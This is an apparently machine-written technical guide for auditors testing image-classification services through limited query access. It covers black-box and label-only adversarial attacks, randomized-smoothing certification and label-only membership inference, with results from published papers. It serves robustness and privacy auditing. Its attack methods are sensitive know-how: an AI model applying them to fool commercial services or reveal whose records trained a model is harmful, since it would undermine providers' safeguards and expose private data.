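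When a service returns only its top score, its reply for the original image leaves out the target class. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start with a picture of the target class. They blend in as much of the original image as they can while keeping the target label in the reply, then adjust the picture to raise the target's score, and repeat. The final picture looks like the original, but the service still gives it the target label.

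### Rank as a coarse score

When the service returns labels without scores, the attack uses the target's position in the list. With a list of $n$ labels, the score is $n$ minus the target's rank. This changes only in whole steps, so Ilyas and colleagues average it over $m$ copies with small random perturbations $\delta_j$:

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl[n - \text{rank}(x + \delta_j)\bigr]$$

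For example, a classifier might return five labels for an image and rank the target third. If the target ranks second for 20 of 50 noisy copies and third for the other 30, then $S = (20 \times 3 + 30 \times 2)/50 = 2.4$. If a small change to the image makes the target rank second for 30 copies and third for 20, $S$ rises to 2.6. The target still ranks third for the image without noise, so that rank alone would not show the progress. If the service returns a single label, $S$ depends only on the share of noisy copies that get the target label.

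The averaging raises the number of queries per search step from 50 to 2,500, because each step needs a value of $S$ at 50 points and each value takes 50 queries. The noise in these experiments also changed each pixel value by at most 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can store. An auditor who has to upload ordinary image files would lose most of this noise to rounding and would need stronger noise.

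Ilyas and colleagues tested the attacks in 2018 on InceptionV3, an ImageNet classifier, with randomly chosen target classes and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05:

| Reply | Images | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full probability vector | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top-1 label | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

The last success rate has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it may not differ from the one above it. The difference in the number of queries is much too large to be chance. At the paper's quoted price for Clarifai of $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the label-only attack would have cost about $6,500 per image and the full-score attack less than $30. The experiments don't show how much a list of five labels would help, because both restricted attacks used a list of one.

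The same paper describes a test on Google Cloud Vision. The original photo showed skiers, and "dog" was not among its labels. The attack started from a photo of a dog and produced an image that looked like the skiers but had "dog" as its top label, with a score of 91%. "Snow" was third with 84%. The test used the scores and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.1, twice the limit in the main experiments. The paper shows one such image, which proves that the service had the weakness but doesn't show how common it was.

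### Walking along the decision boundary

Other label-only attacks start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and bring it closer to the original. Boundary Attack, an early example by Brendel and colleagues (2018), takes a random step along the decision boundary, then a step toward the original image, and keeps the result if the label is still wrong. It needs many queries because it relies almost entirely on random steps and ignores information from earlier queries, according to *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025).

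HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2020, chooses its steps more carefully:

1. Blend the wrongly labeled image with the original, and use binary search to find a point on the boundary.
2. Send noisy copies of that point. Some get a wrong label and some get the right one, and comparing the two sets of noise patterns shows roughly which way the boundary faces.
3. Step further into the wrongly labeled region, then use binary search to return to the boundary at a point closer to the original.

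The labels of the noisy copies are informative because the point is on the boundary. Nearly all noisy copies of the original image would get the same label.

Another group of attacks searches for the best direction instead of the best point. For a direction $\theta$ from the original image $x$, let $g(\theta)$ be the distance to the first wrong label:

$$g(\theta) = \min\{r > 0 : \text{the label of } x + r\,\theta/\lVert\theta\rVert \text{ is wrong}\}$$

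Measuring $g$ takes a binary search, but comparing two nearby directions takes only one query. Suppose the boundary is at distance 10 in the current direction. The auditor changes the direction slightly and sends the image at distance 10 along the new one. If the classifier mislabels that image, the boundary in the new direction is no further than 10, so the new direction is at least as good.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, calculate how much these one-bit comparisons reveal. Let $\gamma$ be the cosine of the angle between the estimated gradient and the true one, so that 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. With $q$ random directions at right angles to each other and an image of $d$ values,

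$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^2] = \frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1) + 1\right)$$

For $d = 150{,}528$ and 200 comparisons, $\gamma$ is typically about 0.03, so the estimate is only slightly better than a random guess. But exact measurements along the same 200 directions would raise $\gamma$ to only about 0.036, since they give $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^2] = q/d$. So once the search has reached the boundary, a label is nearly as useful for this step as an exact measurement. The main obstacle is the number of pixel values, which also affects attacks that use scores.

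Some attacks don't estimate a gradient. RayS, from 2020, searches only directions that change every pixel value by the same amount, up or down. It reverses the signs in large blocks of the image, keeps each reversal that brings the boundary closer, and moves on to smaller blocks. Liu and colleagues improved the starting point by building the first pattern from the mix of coarse and fine detail in the image itself, which takes no queries. Their attack then reverses signs in blocks that fit the pattern. For ResNet-50, the average $\ell_\infty$ distance to the boundary along the first direction was 0.078, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 for the starting points that other attacks use.

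### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks succeed with far fewer queries when the classifier returns only its top-1 label. The table gives untargeted results, including two for versions of CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text:

| Attack | Classifier | Limit | Queries allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | $\ell_\infty$, 0.05 | 100 | 66.0% |
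| | | | 1,000 | 97.5% |
| | | | 3,000 | 100% |
| Liu and colleagues | CLIP (ViT-H-14) | $\ell_\infty$, 0.05 | 1,000 | 78.5% |
| | | | 40,000 | 100% |
| Xu and colleagues, labels alone | CLIP (ViT-L/14) | $\ell_2$, 0.032 per value | 10,000 | 30.7% |
| Xu and colleagues, with two substitute models | CLIP (ViT-L/14) | $\ell_2$, 0.032 per value | 10,000 | 78.8% |

The two papers' CLIP results are not directly comparable because the papers use different models and limits. The $\ell_\infty$ limit allows every value to change by 0.05 at once, which is a larger overall change than the $\ell_2$ limit allows.

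Targeted attacks also now need far fewer queries. Xu and colleagues attacked Swin Transformer, another ImageNet network, using labels alone and starting from a picture of the target class. The average $\ell_2$ distance from the original image was 8.3 after 10,000 queries and 3.8 after 20,000, both below the usual limit of 12.3. Some images may still have exceeded the limit, and the classifier and limit differ from those in the 2018 experiments. Even so, 2.7 million queries is no longer a realistic estimate for such a test.

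Adversarial training, which means training a classifier on adversarial examples, makes the classifier harder to attack. Against one ImageNet network trained this way, the best version of the attack by Liu and colleagues succeeded on 50.5% of images with 1,000 queries. A better attack or more queries might succeed on some of the remaining images.

Liu and colleagues also tested four commercial services, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05. Their attack succeeded on 100% of images for Imagga and Google Cloud Vision, 90% for Baidu and 75% for Tencent, after an average of about 20 queries. These rates depend on what counts as a wrong label, because the images came from ImageNet, whose classes differ from the services' tags, and a picture often has several correct tags. Changing the top tag from "dog" to "snout" is much less serious than changing it to "skiing".

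### Why more output may not give a stronger test

Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and found that research has concentrated on a few kinds of access. Top-*n* scores have received little attention, so Suya and colleagues adapted techniques from attacks that use the complete score vector. The resulting attack was the strongest so far for top-*n* scores, but it was still weaker than attacks that use only the label.

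An auditor who receives the extra scores can ignore them and run a label-only attack, so the best possible attack with scores is at least as good as the best one without them. The result therefore shows that the available methods for top-*n* scores are less developed, and an auditor who picks an attack to match the interface may pick a weak one.

Using scores can also make a search fail. Suppose the top class's logit is at least 20 higher than any other. With two classes, its probability is about 0.999999998, which a service that rounds to four decimals returns as 1.0000. Every noisy copy then gets the same score, so the estimated gradient is 0 and the search can't progress. The provider could cause this by lowering the softmax temperature, without making the classifier more robust. A label-only attack would work exactly as before, so an auditor who has scores should run at least one attack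 that doesn't use them.

Suya and colleagues also object that some researchers compare a new attack with older ones that had less information. When Suya and colleagues gave an older attack substitute models too, a claim in one paper that its new attack was better no longer held. A published ranking of attacks is therefore a poor reason to run only the top-ranked one.

### Transfer from substitute models

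An auditor can also download or train a substitute classifier, use its gradients to turn an image into an adversarial example, and check whether that example fools the service too. This often works because classifiers trained for similar tasks tend to share weaknesses. The method requires no scores from the service, and a first attempt takes one query.

Early targeted attempts mostly failed. Ilyas and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which only 18% of targeted examples made with several substitutes also worked on Clarifai. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, achieved much higher rates by using the service's replies to adjust the mix of substitutes:

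1. Give each of 20 substitute models an equal weight, and alter the image to fool the weighted group.
2. Send the altered image. Stop if it works.
3. Raise and lower the weight of one substitute, make a new altered image for each case, and send both.
4. Keep the weights that worked better according to the service's scores, and go on to the next substitute.

The search is short because it adjusts only 20 weights instead of 150,528 pixel values. Against VGG-19, an ImageNet network, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 16 steps out of 255, the first targeted attempt worked on 54% of images and 96% had succeeded by the 50th query, with an average of 3 queries per image. The method shifts computation to the auditor, since each altered image took about 18 seconds to make on one graphics card.

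Cai and colleagues also tested Google Cloud Vision on 100 images that it had classified correctly, limiting pixel changes to 12 steps out of 255. The attack succeeded on 91% of them with an average of 2.9 queries. It was untargeted, so any change in the top label counted as a success, which makes the result less striking than getting a photo of skiers labelled as a dog. However, the substitute models used different labels from Google's service, which suggests that the weaknesses they share with it are not specific to one set of classes.

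To attack a service that returns only a label, Cai and colleagues ran the search against VGG-19, saved the altered images in order, and sent them to other classifiers until an image worked. Five of six networks returned the target label for nearly every image. On the sixth, a vision transformer called ViT-L-16, the success rate rose from 18% on the first query to 63%. Its design is very different from that of most of the substitutes. The lower rate could mean that ViT-L-16 is more robust or that the substitutes were a poor match, so a failed transfer attack is especially weak evidence of robustness.

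Substitutes can also speed up a search along the boundary, by suggesting directions that are better than random ones. In the calculation by Ma and colleagues, a substitute whose gradient has a cosine of only 0.1 with the true one raises $\gamma$ from about 0.03 to 0.10. Their experiments on Swin Transformer show how much the choice of substitute matters. The table gives the average $\ell_2$ distance after 2,000 queries in an untargeted attack:

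| Substitutes | Average distance |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 39.4 |
| ResNet-50 and ConViT | 18.0 |
| Five models | 12.1 |

Adding ConViT, a transformer like the network under attack, helped more than adding ResNet-50 had. Substitutes can also make a search less effective. In a 20,000-query targeted attack on another transformer, the average distance was 12.7 with two substitutes and 8.3 with none.

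An auditor can download dozens of substitutes for an ordinary photo classifier. There may be none for a classifier of medical scans or factory defects, so the auditor would have to train some on similar images.

### Running the test

The auditor should set the perturbation limit, the goal and the definition of success before sending any queries. Choosing them afterwards makes it easy to produce a high or low success rate on purpose. For a classifier with many similar classes, the definition of success should depend on which errors are harmful. For example, if confusing one dog breed with another is harmless, the auditor can merge all the dog breeds and count only errors that label a dog as something else.

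Images that the classifier gets wrong without any alteration count against robust accuracy, but including them in the attack's success rate would make the attack look better than it is.

Next, the auditor should run several attacks that work in different ways. Suya and colleagues report that attacks that estimate gradients tend to be better at finding the smallest change that works, while other attacks tend to be better at succeeding within a fixed limit, especially an $\ell_\infty$ limit. A reasonable set would include one attack of each kind and one transfer attack. An image counts as broken if any attack succeeds on it. If two attacks each break 60 of 100 images, and 45 images are broken by both, together they break 75, which lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy from 40% to 25%.

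The auditor should then plot the share of broken images against the number of queries. One run is enough for the whole curve if the auditor records the query at which each image first breaks. When several attacks run on the same image, the auditor should add up their queries. The experiments by Liu and colleagues on ResNet-50 show how different the curves can be:

| Queries allowed | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | Liu and colleagues |
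|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

ADBA is a later version of RayS that compares two directions at a time. If an attack's success curve is still rising when the query budget runs out, as RayS's is at 500 queries, a larger budget would probably break more images. A flat curve is harder to interpret because the remaining images may still be vulnerable. HopSkipJump's curve barely rises after 500 queries, but other attacks broke all the images it had left.

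Averages can be misleading too, because papers often calculate them only over successful attacks. In the same experiments, with a budget of 1,000 queries, one version of an attack called Bounce had a median of 8 queries, and the attack by Liu and colleagues had a median of 36. But Bounce succeeded on only 22% of the images, presumably the easiest ones, while the attack by Liu and colleagues succeeded on 97.5%. The curve avoids this problem because it includes every image.

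### Controls for failed attacks

If few attacks succeed, the classifier may be robust, or the test may be weak. To tell which is more likely, the auditor can run the same attacks on a local model whose weakness is known. An ordinary ResNet-50 is a good choice for photos, since published results show that attacks can make it misclassify every test image at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05. The auditor should put the local model behind an imitation of the service's interface, with the same reply format, image size, file compression and query budget.

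Suppose the attacks succeed on 15% of images on the service. If they also succeed on only 20% on the local ResNet-50, the test is too weak to support any claim about robustness. If they succeed on 98% on the local model, the attacks work through this kind of interface and the service is harder to attack than an ordinary network, though the other 85% of images may not be safe.

A local model with adversarial training is a useful second control because it is partly robust. The auditor can attack it once with full access to its gradients and once through the imitation interface. If the first attack breaks 60% of the images and the second breaks 45%, all of them among those 60%, the second attack has missed a quarter of the known weaknesses. It could miss a larger or smaller share on the service, so the auditor shouldn't use this figure to correct the service's result.

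The auditor should also check that the successes are real. Some services give different replies to the same image, so a search that sends thousands of queries will eventually get a wrong label by chance. Resending each successful image several times, along with the original, shows whether the alteration caused the error. The auditor should send the file that the service would receive, because rounding and compression can remove an alteration that worked in memory.

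Some services screen requests for signs of an attack, so the auditor should ask the provider whether such a filter was active during the test. If it was, a low attack success rate reflects the filter and the classifier together, and the classifier alone may be no more robust than the local ResNet-50.

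## Measuring stability from label counts under noise

Attacks put an upper bound on a classifier's robust accuracy. An auditor can also measure how stable the deployed classifier is under random noise by sending it $m$ randomly noisy copies of an image and counting the labels it returns. The auditor can use the same counts to prove that a different classifier, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies, keeps its label under every sufficiently small change to the image. This proof does not extend to the deployed classifier.

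### Stability under random noise

To make a noisy copy, the auditor adds to each pixel value a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. If 950 of 1,000 copies get the same label as the original image, the classifier keeps its label about 95% of the time at this noise level, with a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points. If all 1,000 copies keep the label, the chance of a changed label is probably below 0.3%. The auditor can reuse these labels in some membership tests.

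The result holds only for the chosen $\sigma$. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.25$ is about 64 of the 255 steps in an image file, which makes a photo look very grainy, while $\sigma = 0.02$ is about 5 steps. To test how well the service handles photos from poor cameras, an auditor should use noise levels found in customers' photos. A stable label can still be wrong, because a classifier can return the same incorrect label for every copy.

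When estimating average stability over many images, testing new images usually gives a more precise estimate than testing extra noisy copies of the same images. Suppose the classifier always keeps its label on half of all images, and keeps it on 80% of noisy copies of the other half, for an average of 90%. With 10,000 queries, an auditor could send 5,000 images once clean and once with noise, and measure that average to within 0.8 points. Sending 99 clean images and 100 noisy copies of each would give a margin of about 2 points, but would also show which images are unstable.

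High stability under random noise does not rule out a small alteration that changes the label. Suppose a classifier has a flat decision boundary at an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5 from a color image of 224 by 224 pixels. Noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ moves the image a distance of about 97, but only a tiny part of that movement is toward the boundary. About 97.7% of the noisy copies therefore keep their label, yet an attacker who knows the right direction can change it with an alteration about 190 times smaller than the noise. A neural network might also give wrong labels in a region very close to the image but so small that random copies almost never land in it, in which case all 1,000 copies would keep the label.

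### A guarantee from a majority vote

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, get a worst-case guarantee from the same kind of count by changing the classifier. Their smoothed classifier returns whichever label the original classifier, called the base classifier, gives most often when random noise is added to the input. The method needs only top-1 labels and assumes nothing about how the base classifier works:

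1. Choose $\sigma$ and a failure probability $\alpha$, such as 0.001.
2. Send a small number of noisy copies (100 in the paper's experiments) and note the most common label.
3. Send $m$ new copies and count how many get that label. Call the count $k$.
4. Calculate $\underline{p}$, a lower bound on the label's share over all possible noise, at confidence $1-\alpha$.
5. If $\underline{p}$ is above 0.5, certify the label within the $\ell_2$ radius $$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$$ Otherwise, abstain.

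Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.975) = 1.96$. Step 3 needs new copies because a label may have come first in step 2 partly by luck, and counting the copies from step 2 again would overstate its share.

The bound in step 4 is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the share at which the probability of $k$ or more matching copies is exactly $\alpha$. A spreadsheet or statistics program can compute it as the $\alpha$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $m-k+1$.

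Suppose $\sigma = 0.25$ and 950 of 1,000 new copies get the label "beagle". At 99.9% confidence, $\underline{p} = 0.925$, so

$$R = 0.25 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.925) = 0.25 \times 1.44 = 0.36$$

The auditor can say with 99.9% confidence that the smoothed classifier returns "beagle" for every image within 0.36 of the original. Using the observed share of 0.95 instead of the lower bound would give 0.41, a larger distance than a sample of 1,000 copies can justify at that confidence.

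The formula works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Cohen and colleagues prove that the share falls fastest when the base classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the change. In that case, a change of length $r$ lowers the share from $\underline{p}$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}) - r/\sigma)$. At $r = 0.36$ this is $\Phi(1.44 - 1.44) = 0.5$, the point at which "beagle" could lose its majority. They also prove that guaranteeing a larger radius requires more information about the classifier, such as a better bound on the runner-up's share.

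A radius of 0.36 is small. It allows one pixel value to change by 92 steps out of 255, or about 8,400 of the 150,528 values to change by one step each. Changing every value by 0.05, as the $\ell_\infty$ attacks in the previous section could, gives an $\ell_2$ distance of 19.4, about 54 times the certified radius. The certificate is therefore consistent with those attacks' success rates.

An image file can't store values below 0 or above 1, so the auditor has to clip and round the noisy copies before sending them. The guarantee still holds, because the base classifier can be any function, including one that clips, rounds and compresses an image before classifying it. It also holds if the classifier's replies are random. But if the provider switches to a new model halfway through the copies, the count combines replies from two base classifiers, and the auditor can't use it to certify either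 one.

### How the number of copies limits the radius

Even if all $m$ copies get the same label, the lower bound on its share is only $\alpha^{1/m}$. The largest radius the auditor can certify is therefore

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/m})$$

The table uses $\alpha = 0.001$ and the price that Ilyas and colleagues quoted for Clarifai, 2.40 dollars per 1,000 queries:

| Copies | Largest radius, $\sigma = 0.25$ | Largest radius, $\sigma = 0.50$ | Dollars per image |
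|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 24 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 240 |

At $\sigma = 0.25$, using a thousand times as many copies raises the limit by a factor of only 2.5. Doubling $\sigma$ doubles the limit without requiring more copies, but the added noise makes the copies harder to classify.

Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on 500 ImageNet images, using 100,000 copies of each. They trained a separate ResNet-50 on noisy images for each noise level. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the smoothed classifier returns the right label and the certified radius is at least the one listed:

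| Radius | $\sigma$ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

They also report 19% at a radius of 2.0 with $\sigma = 0.50$. That can't be right, because 100,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 1.91 at that noise level. The result probably belongs to $\sigma = 1.00$.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's robust accuracy. The first classifier in the table therefore has a robust accuracy between 49% and 67% at a radius of 0.5 (ignoring sampling error), and attacking the smoothed classifier could lower the upper figure. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certified accuracy with attack results for a network traffic classifier. The share of inputs that survived attacks was always higher than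 the certified accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to a cautious bound computed from 200 noisy copies of each input, but the gap may also be due to weak attacks, because they were generated on a substitute model.

*LipNeXt* (2026) objects that smoothing can certify a false radius, typically with a probability below 0.1%, and that reducing this risk takes many more copies. The risk matters for security systems that need an absolute guarantee. The objection about copies seems overstated, at least when all the copies agree. In that case, reducing the risk $\alpha$ from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies $m$ needed for the same radius, because $\alpha^{1/m}$ stays the same if $\alpha$ is squared and $m$ is doubled.

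### Certifying a place in the top *n*

Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019) extend the guarantee to a list of labels in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions Against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*. Their smoothed classifier returns the $n$ labels that receive the most votes over the noisy copies. Each copy still contributes only its top-1 label, so an auditor can build a five-label list from a service that returns only one label per query.

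A label leaves the list only when $n$ rivals overtake it. Let $q_t$ be an upper bound on the combined share of the $t$ weakest among its $n$ strongest rivals. The certified radius is the $R$ that solves

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right) = \min_{1 \le t \le n} \frac{1}{t}\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_t) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

The left side is the lowest share the label could fall to after a change of length $R$. The right side is an upper bound on how high the shares of all $n$ rivals could rise at once.

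Suppose the true label, "beagle", gets at least 45% of the votes, "English foxhound" gets at most 48%, and every other label gets at most 5%. The auditor can't certify "beagle" as the top label, because "English foxhound" may have more votes. With $n = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, though, the auditor can certify that "beagle" stays in the top two within a radius of 0.38, because a label other than "English foxhound" would have to overtake it to push it out.

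All these bounds have to hold at once, so Jia and colleagues divide $\alpha$ by the number of classes $K$ and calculate each bound at that stricter level. Using the ResNet-50 models that Cohen and colleagues trained, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and a radius of 0.5, they certified 46.6% of ImageNet images for the top label, 57.8% for the top three and 62.8% for the top five. The guarantee covers whether a label is in the list but not its position.

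An auditor who receives five labels per query can more simply use the yes-or-no question "is 'beagle' in the list?" as the base classifier. If the answer is yes for 950 of 1,000 noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.25$, the ordinary formula certifies the majority answer within the same radius of 0.36.

### Putting a denoiser in front of a commercial service

An auditor can't retrain a commercial service on noisy images, and without that training most classifiers do badly on them. *Denoised smoothing* (Salman et al., 2020) proposes training a second network, a denoiser, to remove the noise from each noisy copy before the auditor sends it to the service. The simplest training method minimizes the squared difference between the cleaned image and the original, and requires no access to the service.

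They tested the idea on an ordinary ResNet-50 for ImageNet:

| Radius | No denoiser | Denoiser trained without access to the classifier | Denoiser trained with full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32% | 48% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 31% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 2% | 19% | 20% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 12% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 4% | 6% |

Lack of access to the classifier lowers certified accuracy by only one or two percentage points. Using a classifier that never trained on noise lowers it more, since Cohen and colleagues certified 49% at a radius of 0.5 with one that had. Access mattered much more on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, where certified accuracy at the same radius was 20% without access and 41% with it.

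Salman and his colleagues also certified predictions from four public vision services (Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai) without access to the underlying models. The ResNet-50 percentages don't apply to these services, which use different models and labels. A poor denoiser could also lower certified accuracy, so a low result is not good evidence that the service itself is unstable.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

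Better denoisers have since become available. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) combines a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, with a separate classifier that had 88.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet images. It reports the best certified $\ell_2$ accuracy at the time on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Some later versions are slow because they take more denoising steps or votes. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such method took up to 52 minutes to certify one ImageNet image, using 10,000 copies on a single graphics card.

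Lei and colleagues train one network to handle the noise and classify the image in a single pass. They report that its certified accuracy on ImageNet was 5.3% higher on average than the 2022 method's, and up to 11.6% higher at large radii, with 85 times less computation. This helps a developer building a new classifier, but an auditor can't replace an existing service's network, so the two-part design is more useful to the auditor even though its certified accuracy is lower.

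*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 85.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_1$ radius of 1.0, compared with 59.4% for an earlier method. An $\ell_1$ limit caps the sum of the absolute changes, which is stricter than an $\ell_2$ limit of the same size, so these results are not comparable with those above. The method also replaces label counts with a linear approximation of the network near each image, which an auditor who receives only labels can't compute directly. *LipNeXt* (2026) avoids random noise by building networks whose outputs can change only by a limited amount when the input changes. Its guarantee has no failure probability, but it holds only for networks designed that way.

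### Which classifier has the guarantee

*Position* (2025), on the gap between certified robustness and security, explains that the certification procedure turns the model into a smoothed classifier and certifies that classifier instead of the original model. If an auditor certifies a provider's service and reports a radius of 0.36 for a picture of a beagle, the result therefore doesn't support advertising that no change smaller than 0.36 can alter the service's reply.

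The two classifiers can disagree even on the original photo. The service might label it "basset" while labeling 950 of 1,000 noisy copies "beagle". Or it might label the original correctly but return "basset" after a change of length 0.1. The certificate would still be valid, because noisy copies of the altered photo would mostly get "beagle". With $\sigma = 0.25$, nearly every copy is about 97 away from the original before clipping, so the auditor has not tested any of the nearby images that an attacker would send.

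The guarantee applies to customers only if they receive the majority vote. Either the provider has to run the vote inside the service, or customers have to add the noise, run any denoiser and count the replies themselves. A vote over 100 copies requires running the classifier 100 times instead of once. Getting a label takes far fewer copies than certifying a radius, but with so few copies the vote sometimes has no clear winner. At $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the ImageNet classifier that Cohen and colleagues tested abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

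An attacker can make abstentions much more common. A change just inside the certified radius may reduce the right label's share to slightly above one half. The smoothed classifier's label is then still correct in theory, but a vote over a limited number of noisy copies can't confirm it. If a moderation service publishes images whenever the vote is unclear, an attacker could get a harmful image through by forcing an abstention.

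## Testing for leakage about the training data

Membership inference shows whether a given record was in the training data, which can itself be private information. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts how cancer patients will react to a drug. Anyone who can show that a particular person's record was in the model's training data learns that the person has cancer.

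Membership inference works because networks tend to be more accurate and more confident on the records they trained on than on new ones. A service that returns only labels hides the difference in confidence, but an auditor can still measure the difference in accuracy.

### Counting errors on members and non-members

The simplest test calls a record a member if the classifier labels it correctly and a non-member if it doesn't. It takes one query, and the auditor has to know the record's true label. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the test is right on the members that the classifier labels correctly and on the non-members that it gets wrong:

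$$\text{test accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{acc}_{\text{train}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{train}} - \text{acc}_{\text{new}}}{2}$$

Here $\text{acc}_{\text{train}}$ is the classifier's accuracy on its training data and $\text{acc}_{\text{new}}$ is its accuracy on new data. Suppose these are 98% and 70%. Out of 100 members and 100 non-members, the test is right about 98 members and 30 non-members, or 64% of the total, compared with 50% for guessing. If the classifier were 99% accurate on training data and 97% on new data, the test would be right only 51% of the time.

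### Testing altered copies of a record

Choquette-Choo and colleagues get more information from labels by querying altered copies of each record, since classifiers tend to keep their labels under larger changes for members than for non-members. They measure this in three ways:

- **Shifted or rotated copies.** The tester sends the original image along with copies shifted by a pixel or two, or rotated by a few degrees, and notes which ones the classifier gets right.
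- **Boundary distance.** HopSkipJump searches for the nearest image with a wrong label. The distance to it is a substitute for the hidden confidence, and is 0 if the classifier gets the original wrong.
- **Noisy copies.** The tester adds random noise and counts how many copies keep the right label. For yes-or-no data, the noise flips some of the answers.

The tester trains a shadow model, a local imitation of the classifier, on known records and uses it to decide how large a distance or count indicates a member. The experiments assume that the tester has similar data and knows the classifier's design.

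The table gives the accuracy of each test on two image datasets:

| Test | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 83.5% | 53.2% |
| Shifted or rotated copies | 84.6% | 53.9% |
| Boundary distance | 88.0% | 57.8% |
| Boundary distance and shifted copies | 89.2% | 58.7% |
| Full probability vector | 88.1% | 55.7% |

The best label-only test did slightly better than the test with full probabilities. The researchers didn't try combining altered copies with probabilities, so this doesn't mean that labels contain more information. Errors alone account for most of the leak on CIFAR-100. By the formula above, the 83.5% result implies that the classifier was 67 percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new data.

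### Defenses that change only the scores

Some defenses against membership inference alter the scores and keep the top-1 label. MemGuard, from 2019, is one of them. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this approach confidence masking. They tested a strong version of MemGuard that could change the scores in any way that left the top label the same. The next table includes their results on hospital, shopping, location and census records, with 10,000 noisy copies per record:

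| Dataset | Errors only | Noisy copies | Scores, no defense | Scores with MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (hospital) | 73.9% | 80.3% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Purchase | 67.1% | 87.4% | 86.1% | 50.0% |
| Location | 72.1% | 89.2% | 92.6% | 50.0% |
| Adult (census) | 58.7% | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% |

MemGuard reduced the score-based test to guessing on all four datasets but had no effect on the label-based tests. The score-based test failed because the testers had tuned it on a model without MemGuard, where high scores indicated membership. A test that ignored the altered scores and counted errors would still have been right 73.9% of the time on the hospital data.

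An auditor who receives scores should also run the errors-only test. If the score-based test does clearly worse, the provider is probably masking the scores, and the auditor should report the errors-only result.

Returning only the top $n$ scores is an older defense of the same kind. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trace it to the paper that introduced membership inference (Shokri et al.). They also cite a 2018 finding by Salem and others that a threshold on the top score alone is enough to infer membership. Since this defense leaves the top score in place, an auditor can still run a basic score-based test. Removing all the scores blocks that test but not the label-based ones.

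Another defense, adversarial regularization, trains the classifier to be accurate while defeating a score-based membership test. In experiments by Choquette-Choo and colleagues, it brought that test to within 3 points of guessing. It partly worked against label-based tests, keeping them within 3 points of the errors-only result, but it barely lowered that result.

### Query costs and small training sets

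For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on 2,500 images, the label-only tests beat the errors-only test by 4 points with fewer than 100 queries per record. The noisy-copies test worked best up to about 300 queries. The boundary-distance test needed about 2,500 queries to match the best score-based test, and the combined test needed about 12,500. Choquette-Choo and colleagues put the price at roughly 10 cents per 1,000 queries, or 25 cents per record for the boundary-distance test. At the price Ilyas and colleagues quoted for Clarifai, that test would cost 6 dollars per record.

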